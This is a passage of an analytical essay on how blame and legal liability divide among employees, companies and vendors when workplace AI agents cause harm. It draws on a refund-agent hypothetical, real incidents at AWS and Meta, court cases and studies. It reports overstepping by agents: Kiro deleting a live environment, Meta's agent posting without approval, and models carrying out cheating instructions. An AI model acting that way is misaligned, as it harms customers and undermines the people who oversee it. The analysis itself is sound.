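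The vendor's share depends largely on what it told its customers. An engineer who had read Anthropic's warning about relying on written instructions, and still put the $50 limit only there, would be more at fault than Anthropic. The reverse would be true if a vendor had advertised such a limit as enforced and it wasn't. (Whether a vendor has to pay is a legal question.)

### An honest request and a dishonest one

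Suppose the company pays goodwill refunds only for parcels that arrive at least three days late. The analyst reads a ticket and asks the agent, "This customer says their parcel was late. Are they due anything?" The tracking record shows that the parcel was one day late, but the agent pays the customer $20 anyway.

The analyst described the ticket accurately, had the authority to make the request, and had no control over how the agent applied the policy. They did nothing wrong, though they should report the mistake if they notice it.

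Whether anyone else is at fault depends on what happened before the agent went into use. If it had made this mistake in thirty of a thousand tests and the engineer told nobody, the engineer is at fault. If the engineer reported the 3% error rate and the head of support accepted it because checking every refund by hand would cost more than the errors, the head of support is responsible for the refund. But the refund is a foreseeable cost of a reasonable business decision, so there is no reason to discipline anybody for it.

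Now suppose the analyst tells the agent that the parcels on four tickets were all a week late, without opening the tickets. Two of the parcels had arrived on time, so the agent issues two wrong refunds. The analyst didn't mean to cheat anyone, but they knew they hadn't checked, they could have checked in a few minutes, and describing tickets correctly was part of their job. They are therefore responsible for the wrong refunds, unless the head of support had told analysts that the agent checks everything itself. In that case it was reasonable to rely on the agent, and the head of support is more to blame.

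Finally, suppose the analyst gets a friend a refund by lying to the agent that the friend's parcel was a week late. The analyst can't issue refunds and the agent made the decision, but the analyst is still responsible for the lie. Similarly, someone who gets money from a shop by lying to the cashier is responsible for the lie, even though only the cashier can open the till.

The engineer may still be at fault. If the tracking system would have disproved the claim, and the engineer never connected it to the agent, the fraud was easier than it should have been. That doesn't reduce the analyst's fault, since one person's responsibility doesn't lessen another's. The company can dismiss the analyst for fraud and also require the engineer to fix the agent.

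When an organisation separates the right to invoke an agent from the agent's powers, the caller is responsible for making an honest and careful request, and the people who built, authorised and sponsored the agent are responsible for what it does with such a request.

A large refund also needs a person's approval. If the analyst lies about a $400 parcel and the approver allows the refund even though their screen shows that the parcel arrived on time, the approver is also at fault. If the engineer left the tracking record off the screen, the approver had the authority to refuse but lacked the information to use it well, and much of the fault moves to the engineer.

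### Amazon's December outage

The invented case is easier to judge than real ones, because everyone agrees on what happened. In mid-December 2025, for example, AWS had an outage that Amazon and the Financial Times explained differently.

Four people familiar with the matter told a newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

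Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, not AI, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it.

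The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage disagree more about which cause to blame than about what happened. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but called their involvement a coincidence. Both the agent's choice and the role's permissions were probably necessary for the outage, since Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment without permission, and the permission would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a less destructive repair.

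"User error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The engineer was using the role, but Amazon didn't say in its statement who had configured it. If an administrator had made the role too broad and the engineer had no reason to suspect it, most of the fault is the administrator's. If the engineer knew, or had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation, more of it is the engineer's. Whoever decided that an agent's changes didn't need a second approval is partly at fault in either case. After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This suggests that the problem went beyond one careless user, but it doesn't prove that AI was the main cause, because a second reviewer catches human mistakes too.

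Kiro inherited its operator's permissions and did nothing that the operator couldn't have done, so the outage is not evidence about agents that have more access than their operators. Limiting Kiro to the operator's access couldn't have helped, because that access was too broad, but giving Kiro a separate account without permission to delete environments would have stopped the deletion.

### Would a senior engineer's signature help?

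Amazon's shopping website failed several times in early March 2026, and one failure of about six hours kept customers from checking out. Fortune (2026) described an email, seen by the Financial Times, from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's technology. He reportedly proposed requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

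Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted. This is a guess, but it would fit both the email and the denial.

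Many companies will consider a rule like this, whether or not Amazon did. It would make the senior engineer an approver, with authority over each change. But it is fair to blame someone for a change they signed off on only if they had time to read it. If eight junior engineers each submit ten changes a day and a proper review takes fifteen minutes, their senior colleague needs twenty hours a day for reviews. The senior engineer will have to skim, so the rule will give the company someone to blame when a bad change gets through without making its website any safer.

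### Bad advice at Meta

An agent can also do harm without using any powerful permission. The Information first reported such an incident at Meta in March 2026. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the agent's incorrect advice, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

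Meta says that nobody mishandled user data. Its spokesperson, quoted by Landymore in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, pointed out that the post was labelled as automated and that the employee's own reply showed they knew this. The spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question, and the exposure wouldn't have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks".

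This explanation is partly right, because the employee who made the change knew that the advice came from a bot, had the access to carry it out and could have asked a colleague first. But it leaves out several other people. Whoever built the agent controlled whether it could post without approval. The engineer who invoked it may have expected to see a draft, in which case they had little chance to stop the post. Someone had also set up Meta's systems so that one mistaken change could expose so much data. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) cites an employee who told The Information that other security issues contributed to the incident's severity.

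In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, says the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. No rule about whose permissions an agent uses would have prevented this, because the employee exposed the data using their own permissions. The refund agent could cause a similar loss by wrongly telling the head of support that a customer is owed $400. If the head of support then pays by hand, the payment system records the refund as issued by a person, and the agent's limits don't apply.

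### The problem of many hands

In each of these cases, several people contributed and each could blame the others. This is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in an article about government. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argues for personal responsibility, which depends on what each person caused and whether they acted willingly. He rejects two common answers. The hierarchical answer is to blame whoever is in charge, which for the refund agent would make the head of support guilty of the analyst's lie. The collective answer is to blame the whole group, so an engineer who had reported the failed tests would be as much to blame as a manager who had ignored them.

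Agents make the problem worse because the contributions can be months apart. An administrator grants access to payments in March, an engineer changes the instructions in June and the analyst makes a request in September. The harm would not have happened without all three actions, so none of these people is excused because the other two also contributed.

Judging people separately works less well when each of them acted reasonably. Suppose the administrator approved $50 refunds for a channel of three people, a colleague later invited forty-seven more for good reasons, and the engineer switched to a new model that was better at most tasks but more generous with refunds. Together, these decisions created an agent that fifty people could easily persuade to give refunds. A company can avoid this only by making it somebody's job to check how such changes combine. This is a good reason to name a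 sponsor before anything goes wrong, provided the sponsor hears about the changes.

### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that this is no longer fair with machines that learn, because neither can predict how they will behave. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

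People are often responsible for harms they couldn't predict in detail. The owner of an aggressive dog is to blame for letting it loose in a park, even without knowing whom it will bite. The engineer can't predict which late parcel the refund agent will misjudge, but the company knew that the agent would sometimes pay the wrong customer, and its refund limits capped the total loss. Whoever chose to use the agent on those terms can be held responsible for losses of that kind and size.

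*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and recommends that policymakers place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent, so that a firm can't use the agent's apparent reasoning to avoid blame. That would close most of the gap in responsibility, but it puts too much of it on the engineer. It would miss a dishonest analyst, or an executive who insists on starting the agent before the tests are finished, because neither of them configures the agent.

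The same paper advises anyone investigating an incident to rely on records that the surrounding software made at the time, not on the agent's own explanation. If the head of support asks the refund agent why it paid for a parcel that was one day late, the model will produce a plausible reason after the event.

A small gap in responsibility probably remains, because an agent may do a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect, even though everyone involved took proper care. Nobody deserves blame for that, but the company can still repay the customer and change the agent. A company that insists on blaming someone anyway will tend to pick the person closest to the accident.

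### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who can take the blame when a larger system fails. The operator protects the system, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Elish's idea to AI, gives the example of Air France flight 447, an airliner that crashed in 2009. Nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. In the paper's medical example, a chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous together, and a nurse gets the blame for not catching the error.

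The analyst who makes an honest request is in a similar position. They are junior and easy to replace, and theirs may be the only human name in the log. Approvers are also at risk if they face hundreds of requests a day.

However, the person closest to a failure is sometimes the right person to blame. The analyst who lied for a friend isn't a crumple zone, and the employee at Meta could have checked the advice. Blame should depend on whether the person could realistically have prevented the harm with the time and information they had. Even if they could, it is unfair to blame only them when others could have prevented it more easily.

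A company can protect its analysts by writing down in advance what they are responsible for. Analysts might be responsible for reading the ticket, describing it truthfully and reporting any mistake they notice, while the engineer and the head of support are responsible for the agent's decisions. A manager would then have to show that an analyst had failed in one of those duties before blaming them.

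### Whom people blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested how people actually assign blame when an AI system is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to get money. The versions differed in who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method. Participants then rated the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100:

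| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money (the AI chose to hack) | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither (the AI chose both the goal and the method) | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user much more if the user had specified the method, but whether the user had chosen the goal made almost no difference. They would probably blame the analyst much more for "tell the system this parcel was a week late" than for "see what you can do for this customer", even if both led to the same refund. That is reasonable up to a point, but it also lets callers escape some of the blame by keeping their requests vague.

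In another of these experiments, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause when the story also mentioned the AI's developer. If the same is true at work, an incident report that leaves out the builder will make the analyst look worse.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's partner was an AI. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discrimination against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't reveal which member had caused the mistake. In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. Across all four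 studies, the human's responsibility was rated 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the AI had less freedom to choose what it did.

These findings are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew what the AI had chosen, and blamed it when it chose the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues left that unclear, and their participants assumed that the human had more control. A company that can't tell whether the analyst or the agent picked the wrong charge may therefore tend to blame the analyst without evidence.

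A manager who does blame the agent still has to decide what to do about it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm from AI. At first they could divide the fault among the victim, the organisation that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and had them divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, they moved some of that blame to the user or the victim rather than the deployer. They did so only because they could no longer blame the AI, as the facts of the case hadn't changed.

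None of these experiments varied whose permissions the AI used. People might be easier on a caller who lacked the authority to act alone, or harder on one who used an agent to get around that limit.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

Delegating to a machine may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by reporting higher numbers than they saw. In the first study, which had 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a simple program to do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the instructions:

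| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The less precisely people had to spell out the cheating, the more of them cheated.

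About a quarter of participants asked for some cheating when they wrote instructions in ordinary language, as the analyst does. The share was similar with written rules and far higher with the dial. Setting the dial is more like what a builder or sponsor does. A head of support who tells the refund agent to "maximise customer satisfaction" may cause many undeserved refunds without asking for any, and may not feel responsible for them.

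Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and AI models responded to instructions to cheat. In the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective way to reduce the models' cheating was to forbid it explicitly at the end of each request. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

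Before an agent replaced the head of support, an analyst who wanted to pay a friend had to persuade a person who might have refused and would probably have remembered the request. An agent that agrees to such requests more readily removes a check that the company may not have realised it had.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that it made people more cooperative in a game where a group has to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Getting an undeserved refund is more like the die game, because in both one person gains by making a false report.

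The company could make vague requests harder by giving analysts a form that asks for the ticket, the charge and the date the parcel arrived. An analyst who wants to cheat then has to enter a false date, which is harder to excuse afterwards than a vague request to be generous. But about a quarter of the people who had to write out an explicit rule for every number still cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported the rolls themselves. The company would therefore still need the refund limits as well as the form.

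## Who is liable in law?

A customer who loses money because of the refund agent can't sue the agent. Its account in the payment system gives it permissions, but no law makes it a legal person, so it can't own anything, owe a debt or appear as a defendant. The company, its employees and its vendor are legal persons, and the customer might have a claim against any of them. Between those parties, employment law mainly determines whether the company may discipline the analyst, and the vendor contract mainly determines whether the company can recover its loss from the vendor.

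### Whose instrument is the agent?

In law, an agent is a person who consents to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal must also agree to this. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. The refund agent can't consent in this sense. Powell explains in an article on AI and legal personhood that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, much as customers treat a till that gives the wrong change as the shop's responsibility.

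The analyst, however, is an agent in the legal sense, and the company is the principal. An employee's authority depends on what they reasonably believe their employer wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, although nobody mentioned couriers.

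Authority of this kind doesn't depend on computer permissions. An analyst whose job includes asking the agent to refund double charges has authority to get those refunds made, even though the payment system would reject the analyst's own login. The analyst has no authority to get a refund for a friend who paid only once, even if the agent would pay it, because nobody could reasonably believe that the company had agreed to that. The right to invoke an agent is therefore some evidence of an employee's authority, but not proof of it.

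If the agent is an instrument, a court still has to decide who was using it. The analyst typed the request, but the company chose the agent, configured it and connected it to the money. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that courts will focus on the person or company that deployed the agent. That seems right for most workplace agents, because an employee who starts one is normally doing the company's work with the company's tool.

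### When an employee only starts the process

In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, an employer is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employee is usually liable too, but an injured customer will normally pursue the employer, which is more likely to be able to pay.

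Suppose the agent emails one customer's record to another customer. If the analyst carelessly gave it the wrong address, the company is probably liable for the analyst's carelessness. But if the analyst made a proper request and the model chose the wrong address, the company can't be vicariously liable, because the analyst did nothing wrong and the agent isn't an employee.

The customer then has to find another basis for the claim. The customer could argue that another employee was careless, such as an engineer who ignored failed tests, or that the company itself was negligent in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. The customer may also have rights under a contract or a privacy law that don't depend on anyone's carelessness. For example, a customer who is owed a refund is still owed it if the agent sends the money to somebody else.

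This could leave customers worse off than when people did the work. If a clerk had carelessly sent the email, the customer would need to prove only the clerk's mistake. When an agent sends it, the customer may need to prove something about how the company built or supervised the agent, and the company holds most of that evidence.

Suppose an analyst misuses the agent to find the home address of a former partner who is a customer. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer, so the company might avoid vicarious liability. But the former partner could argue that the company was negligent because it let fifty people get any customer's address by asking the agent. That argument is easier to make if the agent has broader access than its callers, since the analyst couldn't have opened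 the record without it.

### The chatbot that promised a discount

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled on a dispute over a chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow the discount after travel.

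Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied six days after buying the first. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether a false statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The argument would have been nearly as surprising if a person had given the advice, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

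Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and gave misleading information without taking reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

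Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling isn't a court decision, so courts don't have to follow it. Air Canada also argued its case badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with careful test records and clear terms might do better.

The reasoning still matters for companies that use agents, because Rivers found the airline careless without examining how it had built or tested the chatbot. If courts follow that approach, customers won't need to prove what went wrong inside an agent. If the refund agent promises a customer $400, a $50 limit on what it can pay may not protect the company from a claim based on the promise.

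### A shopping agent and its user

A larger dispute in 2026 concerned an agent that acts for a shopper rather than a business. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site in March. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order because it found that Amazon was unlikely to win.

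The court's decision turned on how the Assistant works:

1. A customer asks the Assistant to do something on Amazon's site.
2. It takes a picture of what the browser shows on the customer's computer and sends that to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers send instructions back to the customer's computer.
4. The customer's computer, not Perplexity's, communicates with Amazon.

The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity hadn't accessed them. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges and applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

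Rivers and the Ninth Circuit both refused to treat software as a separate actor. They looked for the person or company using it, which was the airline in *Moffatt* and the shopper in the Amazon case. A company that runs a refund agent is more like the airline when it deals with its customers, and more like the shopper when its agent logs in to another business's website.

The ruling is narrow because it was an early assessment of Amazon's chances, not a final judgment, and the court left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, including negligence. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result might differ if an agent contacts another company's servers directly. Claude Tag does roughly that, since it works on Anthropic's servers instead of the employee's computer. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full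 Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California has prohibited one version of Air Canada's argument. Under AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The law covers ordinary workplace agents. It defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings, and it has no exception for low-risk uses. If the refund agent sends a Californian customer's details to a stranger, the company can't avoid liability by showing that the model chose the address.

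The customer still has to prove a case. A defendant can dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that another person or company was at fault. Baker Botts says the law doesn't make companies liable for every harm their AI causes, and that companies that tested an agent properly can still show they took care. The law therefore rules out a bad excuse but still leaves a gap in liability when an agent makes a mistake and no employee was careless.

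The word "used", read literally, also covers the analyst who started the agent. If a customer sued the analyst, the analyst couldn't argue that the agent had acted autonomously. The analyst could still argue that the request was reasonable and that the company had configured the agent badly. The law applies only to lawsuits, so it doesn't stop the analyst from making the autonomy argument in a disciplinary meeting.

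### The European duty to provide oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies use certain AI systems, but it doesn't generally settle who must compensate an injured customer. Article 26 requires a company that deploys a "high-risk" system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior analyst who can start an agent but can't overrule it wouldn't qualify, because the overseer would need to understand the system's work and have the power to stop it.

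This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use.

Most ordinary workplace agents won't be covered even then. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, evaluating employees, access to education and operating critical infrastructure. It doesn't list refunding late parcels, summarising support tickets or repairing software in general. An agent that ranks job applicants or scores analysts' work is probably covered. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which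 may clarify some borderline cases.

A general agent that anyone can invoke makes this harder to control. A company might introduce one for support work, and a manager in the same channel might ask it to rank twelve job applicants. The company could have a high-risk use that nobody planned and no trained person was assigned to oversee. Under the Act, a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the heavier duties of the system's provider. It would be safer to deny that agent access to applicants' records than to rely on every employee to know what is in Annex III.

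### Proposals in the US Congress

Two American proposals would put more of the liability on AI developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft, so as of early December 2026 it isn't law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

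If the refund agent sent a customer's record to a stranger, the customer could be a third party with a claim against the model's developer. If the agent only paid undeserved refunds, the company would lose the money, and a business that chose to use the model is less clearly a third party. Lawyers would also argue over the word "unintended", because a dishonest analyst who uses the agent to pay a friend intends the payment, even though the model's developer doesn't.

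An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, treats AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, developers could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system without the developer's permission or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available to be sued and able to pay.

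That could reverse the result in *Moffatt* for a company with a refund agent, since the developer would pay for a defect in the model and the company would leave the case. That seems too generous if the company gave the agent excessive access, although the bill would still let a customer sue the company for its own separate wrongs.

### Has the analyst broken computer-access law?

An analyst who can't open customer records may still learn what they contain by asking an agent that has its own permission to read them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. No leading case has decided how this applies to an employee who gets the information by asking the company's own agent.

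The Supreme Court's main decision on exceeding authorised access concerned Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate. His login allowed the search, but police rules prohibited it for that purpose. The Court ruled in his favour by six votes to three in June 2021 (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad reason.

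According to Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, the majority described the CFAA's test for access as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't access a given part of a system. An agent with its own permissions complicates that test, because an analyst whose own account can't open the customer database can reach it through an agent that the company has deliberately let them use.

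The analyst can argue that the company provided a second way to reach the customer records. It gave the agent access to them, put the analyst in the channel and let the agent answer. The majority in *Van Buren* asked whether a person was entitled to get the information through the access they had been given, and the agent is arguably part of that access. A prosecutor could reply that the company let the analyst request refunds but not browse customer records, and that the database itself was always off-limits.

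A company's written rules may not settle whether access was authorized. Suppose its instructions tell the agent not to show customer records to analysts, but an analyst gets one by inventing an emergency. *Van Buren* left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether contracts and policies count too. Lawfare discusses a footnote that points towards technical barriers such as passwords. An instruction to a model is somewhere in between, because it works through software but the model may not follow it. A court could compare the analyst to someone who guesses a password, or to someone who talks a clerk into opening a file.

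Later appeals court decisions help only a little. In *Conlan Abu v. Stanley Dickson* (2024), a case about access to email accounts, the Sixth Circuit noted that a coworker "from down the hall" may exceed authorised access, so working at the company isn't a complete defence. The court also emphasised that the law covers only intentional violations. Ambro (2025), writing for the Third Circuit, restated an earlier ruling that an employee is authorised to access an employer's computer when the employer gives permission to use it. That suggests the analyst's access wasn't wholly unauthorised, but the analyst could still have exceeded what was authorised.

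Using somebody else's identity is much riskier. In *Nosal II*, the Ninth Circuit held that a former employee whose login the company had revoked acted without authorisation by using a current employee's login. The following table gives the predicted outcomes for the analyst under these decisions, though a court could disagree.

| How the analyst gets the customer's record | Likely result under the CFAA |
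|---|---|
| The agent includes it in an answer to an innocent question | No violation, because the analyst didn't intend to get it |
| The analyst asks for it, and no rule or instruction forbids the agent to share it | Probably no violation, because the company let the analyst ask and the agent answer |
| The analyst invents an emergency to get round a written instruction | Unsettled |
| The analyst logs in as the head of support and asks for it | The strongest case for a violation |

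It's also uncertain who "accessed" the database. If a court applied the Amazon ruling, it would treat the tool's user as the one with access, and here that might be the analyst. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks what legal risk that ruling leaves for users. An employee's lawyer could argue that the company accessed its own database and the analyst only asked a question, because the company's agent doesn't use the analyst's computer or account, whereas the Assistant worked through the shopper's own.

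That answer may not be enough, because federal criminal law can punish someone who wilfully causes another to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves. According to McCarthy, California's computer-access law focuses on the person "accessing or causing the access", and "causing" describes the analyst's part quite well. But the law exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work, which should protect an analyst who was honestly trying to solve a customer's problem.

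An agent may also open records that nobody asked it to. Alston & Bird (2026) observe that responsibility under the CFAA is harder to determine when an autonomous agent breaks into a system and no person knowingly did so. If the analyst asked only for last week's sales figures and the agent searched the payroll database, it would be difficult to show that the analyst intended the search.

If employment law allows it, the company can dismiss an analyst for lying to the agent about an emergency, even if the lie wasn't a crime. To sue the analyst under the CFAA, the company generally has to prove at least $5,000 of loss within a year, and disclosing one customer's address is unlikely to cause that much. A clear rule about what analysts may ask for will be more useful in a disciplinary case than a disputed interpretation of the CFAA.

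### Recovering the money from the vendor

A company that has compensated its customers may want the vendor to pay it back. Whether it can recover the money will usually depend mainly on its contract with the vendor. Baker Botts advises companies to check what the vendor promises about the product, whether the vendor must cover claims from outsiders (an indemnity), and whether the contract caps the vendor's liability.

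Suppose a fault in the agent leads to $40,000 in customer claims, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, $15,000. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the company would have to pay the remaining $25,000 itself. The customers never agreed to the cap, so it doesn't reduce what the company owes them, though they might find it hard to prove a direct claim against a vendor they never dealt with.

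The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asserts in a proposed state law that leading developers routinely use business contracts to disclaim liability and pass it to their customers. The institute has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread, but a company can easily check its own contract. A small business may have little chance of changing the terms. If so, it should limit the agent based on how much the business could afford to lose without the vendor's help.

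Even under a generous contract, the company has to show that the product was at fault and not its own configuration. The vendor will point to any warning that the company ignored. The California law may help the company. Its wording seems broad enough to stop a vendor from arguing that its model acted autonomously, even when the plaintiff is a business customer suing for its own loss. But the vendor could still blame the company for giving the agent too much access. The company will need its test results, a history of the agent's settings and a transcript of the session to respond to that claim.
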